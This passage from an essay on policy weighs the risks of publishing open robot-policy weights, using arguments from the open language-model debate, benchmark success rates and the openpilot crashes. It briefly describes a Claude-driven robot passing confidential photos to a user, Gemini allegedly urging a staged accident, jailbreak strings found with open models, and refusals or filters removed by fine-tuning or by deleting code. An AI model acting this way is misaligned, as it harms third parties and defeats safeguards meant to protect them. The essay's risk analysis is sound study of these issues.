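Foreign availability also depends partly on American decisions. Unitree built UnifoLM-VLA-0 with the help of GR00T, so NVIDIA's openness probably saved Unitree time. An American developer that kept its next model private could deny that help to a company on the Pentagon's list. This is a better national security argument for restriction than the argument from scarcity, because it holds even if Chinese companies can build such models themselves. Restriction would only delay Chinese developers, perhaps briefly, since they have their own backbones and far more humanoids in use to collect data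 from.

The harm would fall on American and allied users. A university that cannot get Google's model, and finds no up-to-date American alternative, will probably use a Chinese one. That would increase the dependence that Moolenaar warns about and put more weights of uncertain origin into American laboratories. NVIDIA's appeal to US technology leadership also serves its commercial interests, but it is sound on this point, because the United States needs competitive open models of its own to reduce the use of Chinese ones.

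A government that wanted to restrict weights could compare each model with the best Chinese one already available, preferably on real robots. Withholding a model that did no better would protect very little. If the model were clearly better, officials would have to weigh the likely delay to Chinese companies against the loss to everyone else. They would also have to assess the marginal risk separately, which is how much the release would add to what a malicious user could already do.

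## Which arguments about open language models apply to robot policies

Most arguments about open robot weights come from an older dispute over language models. Some apply to robots almost unchanged, but others hold only for models that produce text and can spread at almost no cost, which is not true of models that need a robot.

### The dispute over language models

In 2023, Meta was publishing its Llama models, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to theirs only through their own servers. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open-source software had done much more good than harm, and thought the models of that time were probably not capable enough for the worst kinds of misuse, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. But they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous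 to publish, at least at first.

Seger and colleagues base their argument on a difference between ordinary software and AI models. Openness usually helps the defenders of ordinary software more than the attackers, because many people can find and fix its faults. Faults in a neural network take longer to study and are harder to fix, and nobody can make users install the fix. An attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards and may learn how to attack closed models. For example, researchers had used two open models to find strings of characters that made GPT-4, Bard and Claude obey harmful requests. Seger and colleagues recommended alternatives such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors.

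The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which reviewed the question at President Biden's request, reached a more permissive conclusion. NTIA (2024) advised against restricting the open models then available. It recommended that the government collect evidence and set thresholds in advance, so that it could restrict later models if necessary.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Imitating an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, they trained the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology and hacking. The trained model refused almost no unsafe requests and lost little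 ability.

The altered model still did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology it was at most slightly better than the open models already available. Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so the advantage of gpt-oss over them is probably even smaller than the comparison suggests. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

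The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026, said the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. It also cautioned that a series of releases may add a lot of risk even if each one adds little. In July, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and American companies began to worry that the US government would restrict open weights.

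NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories including Hugging Face, opposed "premature restrictions". According to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI joined later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban but wanted mandatory safety testing for both open and closed models, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

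In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Officials told companies they were considering including open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). In China, the safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published their own proposal in November. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, because developers have few ways to reduce the risk after releasing an open model.

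The two sides now agree on many of the facts. The NVIDIA letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* defends open models but accepts that users can sometimes remove refusals very easily. The two sides disagree mostly about how dangerous the models are and how governments should respond.

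### Planners and policies

A language model provides information or plans, and a person usually has to act on them. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, by the founders of the new Physical AI Safety Institute, cites as an example a pending lawsuit that alleges Google's Gemini told a man to stage an accident that would destroy a truck at Miami's airport. The man waited, but the truck did not come, and he went home.

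Unlike a language model, an action policy such as π0 can carry out physical tasks but cannot give advice. It can move a bottle from a shelf to a box, for example, but cannot tell anyone what to mix in it. Publishing its weights therefore shares movement skills but very little dangerous knowledge. Some knowledge remains in π0's backbone, PaliGemma, but that model was already public.

Many robots pair a policy with a planner, a reasoning model such as Google's ER 2. Suppose someone asks a household robot to make the stairs dangerous for a roommate. The planner might choose oil and instruct the policy to pick up a bottle and pour. The planner has enough information to refuse, but the policy receives only two instructions that would be ordinary in a kitchen.

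Both sets of arguments apply to such a robot. If the planner runs on a company's server, the company can monitor it and improve its refusals. But the robot's owner may be able to keep the same policy and replace the planner with an open language model with its refusals removed. A developer that publishes only a policy therefore can't rely on someone else's planner to screen instructions.

Few authors address open robot weights directly. Palma (2026), who works at Hugging Face, argues for openness in *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe*, but accepts that export controls and rules on dual-use research should apply to robotics. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti and the arms researcher Vincent Boulanin, in IEEE Spectrum's *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma*, want robotics to remain largely open, but with risk assessments, screening before publication and restricted access to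 some code and data. They discuss open robotics in general more than trained weights. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, list deliberate physical harm among the risks of AI in robots and propose mandatory testing and certification.

Researchers who develop robot policies often treat misuse safeguards as irrelevant to their work. A checklist used in machine learning papers includes an item on safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. *PACE* (2026), which comes with downloadable policy checkpoints, marks this item "N/A". So do *ALAM* (2026) and *NS-VLA* (2026), and *NS-VLA* adds that a manipulation policy fine-tuned on public simulation benchmarks poses no high risk of misuse. *Lift, See, Act* (2026) gives the same answer but calls for controlled safety conditions in any real-world use.

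These answers may well be right for small research policies. But the checklist's examples of risky releases are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so it does little to prompt roboticists to think about physical harm.

### Release cannot be undone

The argument that developers cannot fully recall or correct released weights applies fully to robot policies. If Physical Intelligence discovered that π0 tends to swing one kind of robot arm toward people in poor light, it could delete its files and publish a warning, and Hugging Face could remove the copies on its site. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such removals are a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. Physical Intelligence also could not make the publishers of hundreds of fine-tuned versions adopt a correction.

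Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. Waiting has an extra advantage in robotics because the hardware is changing. A policy published while capable humanoids are rare will still be available when they are cheap. By then, however, newer open policies will probably perform better, and some of the robots the older one was trained to control may be out of production.

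Unlike language model developers, robot manufacturers can recall their machines, or update the low-level controllers to limit speed and force, even while the weights remain in circulation. That could protect the customers of a company that sells finished robots, but it would not help with an arm that someone had built at home.

### Fine-tuning can remove safeguards

Wallace and colleagues had to retrain gpt-oss to stop it from refusing requests, but other safeguards are easier to remove. Seger and colleagues report that a user could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code.

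A policy that has learned only to imitate demonstrations has no refusals to remove, because the demonstrations don't include people declining tasks. In *HazardArena* (2026), a safety benchmark for VLAs, π0 was fine-tuned only on safe tasks and then succeeded almost as often on hazardous tasks (33%) as on safe ones (36%).

The argument would matter more if developers added refusals, which seems possible. When the fine-tuning data included refusal examples, π0's success on hazardous tasks fell to 4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. Someone with the weights could probably train those refusals away, as people do with language models.

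Honest users might also remove safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a language model's safeguards. Many people use language models without fine-tuning them, but users usually have to fine-tune a robot policy before running it on an unfamiliar arm. If this weakens the policy's refusals in the same way, ordinary installation could remove much of the protection.

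A backbone or planner may have learned to refuse harmful requests during its language training, but it does so less reliably when the output isn't text. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair asked for a written answer, and the other asked the model to mark a point or box in an image, which a robot could use to decide where to reach. Refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the image-marking requests, depending on the subject. Adding safety instructions to the prompt didn't close the gap. The researchers propose a fine-tuning method to improve refusals.

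*The Case for Physical AI Safety* gives a similar example. In an experiment, Anthropic's Claude was steering a robot when it photographed confidential material and gave the pictures to the user who had asked for them. Language safeguards may therefore fail on a robot before anyone tampers with them, which leaves less for an attacker to remove.

Refusals may also be the wrong kind of protection against harmful actions. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that harmful text is harmful in itself, whereas the harm in an action depends on whether the user had authority to order it. The paper is about AI agents in general, but its argument also applies to robots. A robot that carries a parcel away from a doorstep makes the same movements whether it is helping the owner or stealing.

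The paper proposes enforcing limits at the point of action. On a robot, that could mean a locked door, a restricted work area or a controller that rejects certain commands. Publishing a policy's weights doesn't remove any of these limits, but the robot's owner can often remove them. *HazardArena* also includes an external check, in which a vision-language model monitors the scene and can make the robot hold still. Given both images and text, one such model detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property. A user running the policy on a private computer could leave this check out, as with Stable Diffusion's filter.

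### The developer cannot monitor use

A company that hosts a language model can look for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can do neither when people run the weights themselves. But when a robot policy runs offline, as Google DeepMind's On-Device models can, the developer can't monitor requests this way even if it never publishes the weights.

| | Hosted model | Licensed copy running offline | Open weights |
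|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see requests? | Yes | Only if the user sends records | Only if the user sends records |
| Does it know who has the model? | It knows the account holders | Yes, unless a copy leaks | Mostly no |
| Can it cut off a user? | Yes, at once | It can withhold updates or go to court | It has no technical means |
| Can it correct a fault? | Yes, for everyone | It can contact every customer | It can publish a new version |

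A developer that licenses a private policy to customers who run it offline knows who they are but doesn't monitor how they use it. It therefore can't give loss of monitoring as its main reason for not publishing the weights.

Monitoring would also reveal less about a robot's use than about a chatbot's. A request for help growing a pathogen is suspicious in itself, but to judge "put the bottle in the box" the company would need to see the room as well. Palma objects that closed robots could send floor plans, conversations and views of elderly relatives to corporate databases by default, and close monitoring of a household robot would require much the same kind of recordings.

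Another argument in this group, about tracing fakes, mostly does not apply to robot policies. Tse and colleagues worry that people can remove the hidden markers that identify AI-generated text and images, which makes fakes harder to trace. A robot's movements don't need such a marker. If a robot hurts someone, investigators may have the robot itself, including its parts and possibly its stored data, even if the policy's developer never learns of the incident.

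### Copying weights and acquiring robots

Someone who gets a language model to write one fraudulent message can produce a million more for little beyond the cost of computing, but a robot policy needs a physical robot to carry out each action. Palma bases the case for openness mainly on this difference, since people can download software instantly but can't download motors, batteries or factories. Palma compares robotics with biology, where the most effective controls apply to companies that make DNA to order, and argues that robot safety rules should likewise focus on physical bottlenecks.

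Righetti and Boulanin reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They point to Ukrainian soldiers who have adapted commercial drones with spare parts, 3D printers and open-source software, and warn that criminals could do the same. They think harm from the misuse of open robotics is more likely than harm from nuclear or biological research, because those fields require far more resources.

Both can be partly right, because hardware limits how many robots an attacker can use much more than it limits access to a single one. An attacker with a checkpoint would still need time to acquire a thousand robots. The parts for one small arm cost only a few hundred dollars, though such an arm can't do much damage.

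The comparison with DNA is also imperfect because a DNA company can check what a customer has ordered, while a seller of hobby motors can't tell from an order what the motors will be used for. Controls on hardware are more practical for humanoids and robot dogs, which come from fewer manufacturers. Righetti and Boulanin note that Boston Dynamics and some other companies already have terms of use that could let them deny updates to a customer who misuses a robot.

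An attacker could also take over other people's robots instead of buying them. An intruder who exploited a weakness like Unitree's remote-access service might use an open policy to operate a whole fleet. In that case, securing the robots' software would help more than restricting the policy, since the intruder could also control the robots manually or with simpler programs.

Hardware provides even less protection against accidents, because faults spread through robots that customers buy for ordinary reasons. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, one flaw can cause related failures in all of them. If ten companies built warehouse robots on the same base policy, and it failed to recognize a person kneeling, robots from all ten might have the same accident. A closed policy sold to ten companies would create the same danger, but its developer would know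 which companies to warn.

### Concentration of power

Supporters of open language models argue that published weights keep a few large companies from controlling AI and help small firms compete. One reason to apply this argument to robotics is that building a model from scratch is expensive. By mid-2026, startups developing robot foundation models had raised at least $7.9 billion, including $1.07 billion at Physical Intelligence, according to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*. A small company can't match that funding, but it can download π0 and fine-tune it on its own recordings.

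Unitree has built on GR00T, and users have uploaded hundreds of policies built on open models. It is much harder to show that small firms have gained customers or market share by doing so. The uploads include an unknown number of student projects and experiments, and neither Palma nor the NVIDIA letter gives figures for robotics companies.

Open weights also leave other kinds of concentration in place. Developers with many robots at work can collect data that a small firm can't. NVIDIA's free models can make the market for models more competitive while strengthening NVIDIA's position in hardware.

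The stakes could eventually be higher than with language models. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* warns that anyone who controlled many versatile robots would be very powerful and hard to stop. Palma worries about homes and hospitals that depend on robots whose supplier can force updates or shut down a central service.

When a supplier closes, open weights help robot owners only if they can install them. A hospital with a suitable open policy could keep its robots working, provided the robots accepted commands from other software. If the manufacturer had locked the low-level controller, the hospital could not use a downloaded policy to move them.

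## How much open robot weights would help someone intent on physical harm

Open robot weights currently offer little help to a person who wants to hurt someone. Most open policies fail more often than they succeed at unfamiliar tasks, and an attacker could instead steer a robot by hand, program it to repeat a movement, or attack without a robot. But the policies are quickly becoming more reliable. Careless users are already more likely than attackers to cause injuries.

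### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet, so the model's answers alone don't show that it makes anyone less safe. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

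1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two examples. In the first, finding software flaws, the added risk was low because attackers had tools for this long before open models, and defenders can use the new tools too. In the second, open image generators added considerable risk of fake sexual images because people could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then use the result.

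A robot policy could resemble either example. It would help an attacker little if it can only do what a person with a remote control can do, but much more if somebody can fine-tune it once and pass it to many people who lack the skill to control a robot.

The framework covers known kinds of deliberate misuse. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, so even a complete assessment would not be enough to decide whether to publish a model.

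### Who might misuse a robot

Kapoor and colleagues criticize researchers for grouping very different threats under "cybersecurity", and "physical harm" is just as broad a term. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) place misuse on a scale. At one end, a user with no harmful intent tests whether a robot will obey a mildly unsafe request. At the other, an attacker uses the robot as a weapon. In between, ordinary users discover dangerous behavior that the designers did not anticipate.

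Deliberate attackers also differ in how much they need published weights. A state needs them least because it can train its own policies. An organized group could hire engineers and buy several robots. A lone person with a small budget could not build a robot policy, so a free download makes the largest difference to what that person can obtain. Whether it makes much difference to the harm they can do depends on what other ways of causing harm are available to them.

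### What people can already do

Most violence requires only ordinary tools, and a robot would usually be slower, more expensive and more conspicuous. Its main advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to be present, but remote control already makes that possible.

A remote operator is also much more capable than current policies. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies on 18 real-world tasks, such as stacking bowls and inserting a charger. Human experts who controlled the robots remotely succeeded in every trial, while the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8%. The experts had each practiced for more than 1,500 hours, so a beginner would do worse but would still contribute eyesight and judgment that the policies lack.

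Scripted motion requires less attention because a robot can repeat a programmed movement indefinitely. It can hit whatever is in the way but can't adjust if the target moves. Consumer drones already fly preset routes, and armies have put autopilots on cheap drones. The open policies discussed here mostly control arms and humanoids, so they would add little to a drone.

Existing defenses, such as locked doors and laws against assault, don't depend on whether the software is open. But many of the protections built into robots are meant to prevent accidents, not deliberate misuse. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, fewer dealt with cybersecurity, and key safety standards lagged behind the technology. These gaps would help an intruder who took over other people's robots, with or without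 an open policy.

### What a learned policy would add

A good enough policy would let a robot work without a person at the controls and adjust to a new scene. It would also replace some of the operator's skill and let one person run several robots.

Current open policies reduce the skill a person needs by less than one might expect, because users usually have to fine-tune them. Recording 50 demonstrations of a task means performing it 50 times by remote control, and someone who can do that already has the skill to cause the harm directly. Fine-tuning is worth the trouble only if the robot will repeat the task many times or the person plans to copy the result to other robots. This obstacle is shrinking, since newer models such as GR00T 2 need far fewer demonstrations.

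*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,284 trials of seven publicly available policies on real Franka arms at seven universities. The evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings, and nobody fine-tuned the policies for them. The policies handled new camera angles, lighting and backgrounds well. They were most reliable at simple actions, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. They often failed at tasks that involved tools, cloth, precise alignment or several steps, and they sometimes froze.

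### How often open policies succeed

More recent tests provide success rates. On *RoboDojo*, a demanding test, the policies did poorly even after training on demonstrations of the tested tasks. *LM-X* (2026) reports better results on seven real-world tasks, also after task-specific training. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tested policies on a real Franka arm with tasks new to its own model. NVIDIA publishes a leaderboard for RoboLab, a simulation benchmark of 120 tasks on which the policies receive no specific training.

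| Test | Trained on the tested tasks? | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks, real arm, February 2026 | No | Not reported | 7.5% | 12.5% (N1.6) | *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* |
| RoboLab, simulation, December 2026 | No | 5.0% | 28.0% | 7.2% (N1.6) | NVIDIA |
| RoboDojo, real arms, July 2026 | Yes | 1.7% | 12.8% | 1.7% (N1.7) | Chen and colleagues |
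| LM-X comparison, real robots, August 2026 | Yes | Not reported | 36.4% | 50.7% (N1.7) | *LM-X* |

The tests differ too much in difficulty to compare the rows directly, but these policies were unreliable in all of them. Success also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), which tests policies on inexpensive hardware, π0.5 put bread on a plate in all five trials under unfamiliar conditions but never stacked blocks successfully. An attacker would need just one suitable task to work, so a low average is only partly reassuring.

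Newer open policies perform better. Runway's Praxis-1 scores 46.2% on RoboLab overall and 40.0% on its complex tasks, where π0.5 scores 13.5% and π0 scores zero. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab ranks policies in much the same order as real-world tests in RoboArena. That supports the ranking, but Praxis-1 would not necessarily succeed 46% of the time on a real robot.

### Why small gains in reliability matter

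A task with several steps fails if any step fails. If a policy succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For a five-step task, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time at each step completes all five about 17% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time at each step does so about 77% of the time.

The calculation assumes that one mistake ends the attempt. If the robot can detect a failed step and retry it once, the chance of completing that step rises from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^2$, for example from 70% to 91%.

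| Success per step | Five steps | Ten steps | Five steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 62% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 99% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | More than 99.9% |

Real robots fall between these cases. A robot may easily pick up a dropped cup, but it can't easily undo a spill. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) shows how much extra attempts can help. Its RoboDawn system uses a vision-language model to control a robot. After one demonstration per task, RoboDawn completed 31.2% of simulated RoboDojo tasks with a limit of 60 commands and 47.2% with a limit of 240. The paper attributes the gain to RoboDawn's ability to recover from failures.

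A robot that completes each step 70% of the time would be of little use to someone planning harm, who would have to watch and correct it and might as well steer it by remote control. At 95%, the person could leave the robot alone for a short task and expect it to succeed about three times in four. At 99%, one person could start many robots and supervise none of them, which remote control doesn't allow.

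Several unreliable robots can partly substitute for one reliable robot. If ten robots each had a 17% chance of completing a task, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 84%. The actual benefit of extra robots would be smaller, because robots running the same policy in similar surroundings would tend to fail for the same reason, and the failures might alert people.

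Success rates are also changing fast. On July 3, 2026, the best policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks succeeded 8.8% of the time. A month later the best reached 14.9%, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026), and in September RoboDawn reported 47.2%. Human experts who steered the simulated robots scored 76.0%. A risk assessment that relied on the July figure would have been out of date by September.

### Language models that control robots directly

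Some of the recent progress comes from general-purpose AI models that control robots without a VLA, so a person might not need open robot weights to make a robot act on its own.

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of a simulated arm. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on ten RoboLab tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects, while π0.5 succeeded in 18. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents with no training on robot demonstrations averaged 99.0% on another benchmark, compared with 82.6% for programs written by human experts. Open robot weights may therefore soon add nothing to what a language model can do on simple tasks.

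Open robot weights still matter for harder physical work. Galbot tested simulated robot hands on jobs such as hanging a mug and sorting bottles, scoring them out of 100 with credit for partial progress. Astra alone scored 16.6, a fine-tuned π0.5 scored 44.2, and the two together scored 61.6. Astra supplied only about 12% of the movements in the combined system, mostly to fix missed grasps and failed placements.

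Astra was also slow. A 30-second walking test required 250 requests to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. Galbot paused the simulation during each request, but a real person would have kept moving. An open policy can react within a second or two, and it can run offline. For tasks involving people who are moving, speed is probably the largest advantage that open robot weights currently provide.

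### Accidents are likelier than attacks

An attacker needs a policy to work, but its failures can cause accidents. In RoboDojo's real-world tests, π0.5 failed in about 87% of trials. Most such failures are harmless, but the robot is still moving when they occur. *X2Real* (2026) found that the policy DreamZero completed only 4.9% of simulated tasks but scored 34.2 out of 100 for partial progress. On a real robot, a half-finished task could leave a heavy object hanging from the gripper.

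There are also far more potential accidents than attacks, because almost everyone who downloads a checkpoint wants to do something harmless with it, and any of them could stand too close to the robot. Many open policies have little protection against such accidents. The RoboArena team ran each new policy with a specially trained evaluator ready to step in before sending it to other laboratories, mainly to protect the robots. A student at home is unlikely to have such help.

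With present models, accidents seem clearly more likely than deliberate attacks. Open weights probably increase the risk of accidents because they let more people run unpredictable robots. The increase may be modest, since some of those people would otherwise use their own software, which might be worse, and many of them have weak hobby robot arms.

More reliable policies would make each robot more useful to an attacker and less likely to injure someone by mistake. But people would also use more robots, so the total number of accidents could still rise. With one attempt per robot, 100 robots that fail 30% of the time produce 30 failures, while 10,000 robots that fail 1% of the time produce 100.

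### The incident record

A brief news search in late 2026 found no injury traced to an openly released VLA. The search did not cover the specialized incident databases, so it can't rule one out.

Robots running other kinds of software have injured people. In June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an article from The Asia Business Daily, reports that he was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot had worked "as intended". Robots at such shows perform programmed moves. Another G1 had injured a child in March by swinging its arm during a dance.

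Conventional industrial robots can cause much worse injuries. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case, based on a US workplace regulator's report. A worker went inside a machine to fix a laser and closed the safety door, and the robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines. Accidents like this show how much damage a robot can do without any learned policy, and so how high the baseline risk is.

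Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after the introduction of AI-controlled robots. The reports are a warning about AI in factories generally and don't isolate the effect of open weights.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that open policies are safe. News stories about robot accidents usually name the robot, as they did with the G1, but seldom name the model that controls it. A hobbyist who gets a bruised hand has little reason to report it. Even after a serious accident, investigators might not discover that a company's product began as a copy of π0. Developers could improve the record by asking users to report injuries and near misses, along with the checkpoint and robot involved.

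### New defenses

Discussing fake sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody could realistically stop the spread of image generators that run on a phone or laptop, but they thought that action against models tailored to produce such images was feasible and justified. The same distinction would work for robots. If someone uploaded a version of π0 fine-tuned to attack people, Hugging Face could remove it and leave the original available. As with other removals, this would mainly hinder casual users.

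Better security and built-in limits that owners can't easily remove would also help prevent harm, whether the attacker used an open policy, a closed one, a script or remote control.

### Will the added risk stay small?

There are good reasons to think open robot weights will give little help to someone intent on physical harm. A person who wants to injure a particular victim will nearly always have an easier method than a robot, and better robot policies won't change that. Someone who wants to act from a distance can use remote control. Copies of π0 and comparable Chinese models are already in circulation, so another release of similar quality adds hardly anything. An attacker also still has to obtain, move and maintain the robots.

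This argument is convincing for a single attack with one robot but weaker for an attack with many, because the alternatives then require many skilled operators. Cheap humanoids would make such an attack more practical. They could use tools, doors and stairs designed for people and, if common, would attract little attention.

Prices are already falling for simpler robots. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a robotics newsletter, compares a $25,000 mobile robot with newer designs that cost less than a tenth as much. If capable humanoids also get cheaper, hardware will become a smaller obstacle just as policies become reliable enough to run without supervision.

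A checkpoint can also become more dangerous after its release. In Galbot's tests with robot hands, for example, Astra's corrections made π0.5 more capable without any change to its weights. The developer of an open policy can't know which planners people will pair with it a year later. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that a comparison of open language models at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, and they recommend setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new evaluation.

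A useful measure for robot policies would be how many robots one unskilled person could run unattended on unfamiliar tasks. At present success rates, that number is close to zero for complicated tasks. Once open policies succeed at about 95% of steps, or reliably recover from mistakes, developers will need to repeat the assessment before they publish the next model. They should also repeat it if the price of a capable humanoid falls sharply, even if the policies haven't improved.

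## What happened when driving and drone software was open

Open robot policies are too new to have much of a safety record, but for years people have been able to download software that drives cars and flies drones. openpilot, from the American startup comma.ai, steers and brakes ordinary cars, and US regulators are investigating it after three deaths. ArduPilot, an autopilot that began as a hobby project, guided Ukrainian drones to Russian bombers in 2025.

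### The letter that ended the comma one

In 2016 George Hotz, the founder of comma.ai, planned to sell the comma one, a device that would let an ordinary car steer and brake by itself under a driver's supervision. On October 27 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent a letter formally ordering the company to provide information. The agency warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective (Fortune, 2016).

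The order contained 15 questions, beginning with how an owner would install the device. Hotz had until November 10 to answer or face a fine of $21,000 a day, according to The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016). NHTSA "strongly" encouraged him to delay selling the device until he could ensure it was safe, but did not ask him to cancel it. He canceled it the next day and wrote on Twitter that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

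Robohub criticized NHTSA, arguing that a tiny startup couldn't do the testing that a large carmaker could. Tesla could also answer many of NHTSA's questions more easily, because its Autopilot was not purely a machine learning system. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* defends the agency, saying it was only asking comma.ai for the same assurance of safety as everyone else in the industry. That seems right about the letter. But it is hard to document how a system will behave when it has learned from recordings, as Robohub recognized, and the developer of a VLA would face the same difficulty.

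About a month later, comma.ai published its driving software as openpilot. The code is under the MIT license, which allows any use. The project's front page, *openpilot*, adds a disclaimer that the software is for research only and is not a product. It also requires users to cover comma.ai's costs if someone sues over their use of the software.

The company later went back to selling devices. Its current model, the comma four, costs $999 and attaches to the windshield. During setup, the owner enters the web address of the software to install, so installing a stranger's modified version is as easy as installing the official one.

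In August 2017 Hotz told Fortune (2017) that 73 drivers were using openpilot. By 2025 comma.ai counted more than 10,000 active users and more than 100 million miles driven. Its home page, *meet comma four*, quotes one owner who has driven more than 24,000 miles with the system. Thousands of people have used "research" software for their daily driving, and the disclaimer does not seem to have deterred many people.

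### Limits outside the neural network

A neural network in openpilot looks at the road and chooses where to steer. It has no direct connection to the wheels. Its commands pass through a small circuit board, the panda, which runs conventional code and can block them. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog, sets out three rules:

1. The driver must always pay attention. A camera watches the driver's face, and openpilot sounds an alert if the driver looks distracted.
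2. The driver must always be able to take over. Pressing the brake pedal makes the panda stop passing on openpilot's commands.
3. The car must not change course faster than the driver can react. The panda rejects commands outside set limits.

comma.ai follows international driver-assistance standards for steering. According to the project's *Safety* page, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one meter sideways at the maximum allowed command. That should give an attentive driver time to correct it. comma.ai also limits braking, and one version for Hondas capped it at about a quarter of the maximum, or 0.3 g.

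Because these protections don't depend on the network, comma.ai tells users they can replace the driving model without affecting functional safety. If someone installed a badly trained network, the panda would still prevent it from jerking the wheel. NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence can't promise anything like this for their robot models, because they don't supply the controller.

The design protects people from sudden actions by the car, but it relies on the driver when the car fails to act. The blog post's claim that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system like openpilot is true only if the driver is watching, because a car that does nothing about a parked truck ahead will hit it unless the driver intervenes.

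The braking limit makes this worse. At 65 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 0.3 g needs about 140 meters to stop, compared with about 55 meters for hard braking on a dry road. A stricter limit would prevent more unnecessary emergency stops, which can cause rear-end collisions, but it would leave more of the necessary ones to the driver.

### Five crashes

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot and comma.ai's last three generations of devices, about 30,000 in all. It listed five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four injured 11 others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). So far, NHTSA thinks openpilot may not have detected the vehicles or responded adequately. All five are failures to act, which the panda can't prevent.

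One of the fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 struck an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. According to a summary on 凤凰网 of TechCrunch's reporting, the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot, meaning a modified version that someone else maintains. comma.ai told NHTSA that the device appeared to be running third-party software. Nothing published so far shows that FrogPilot's changes contributed to the crash, and comma.ai warns that openpilot itself can have trouble with stationary vehicles.

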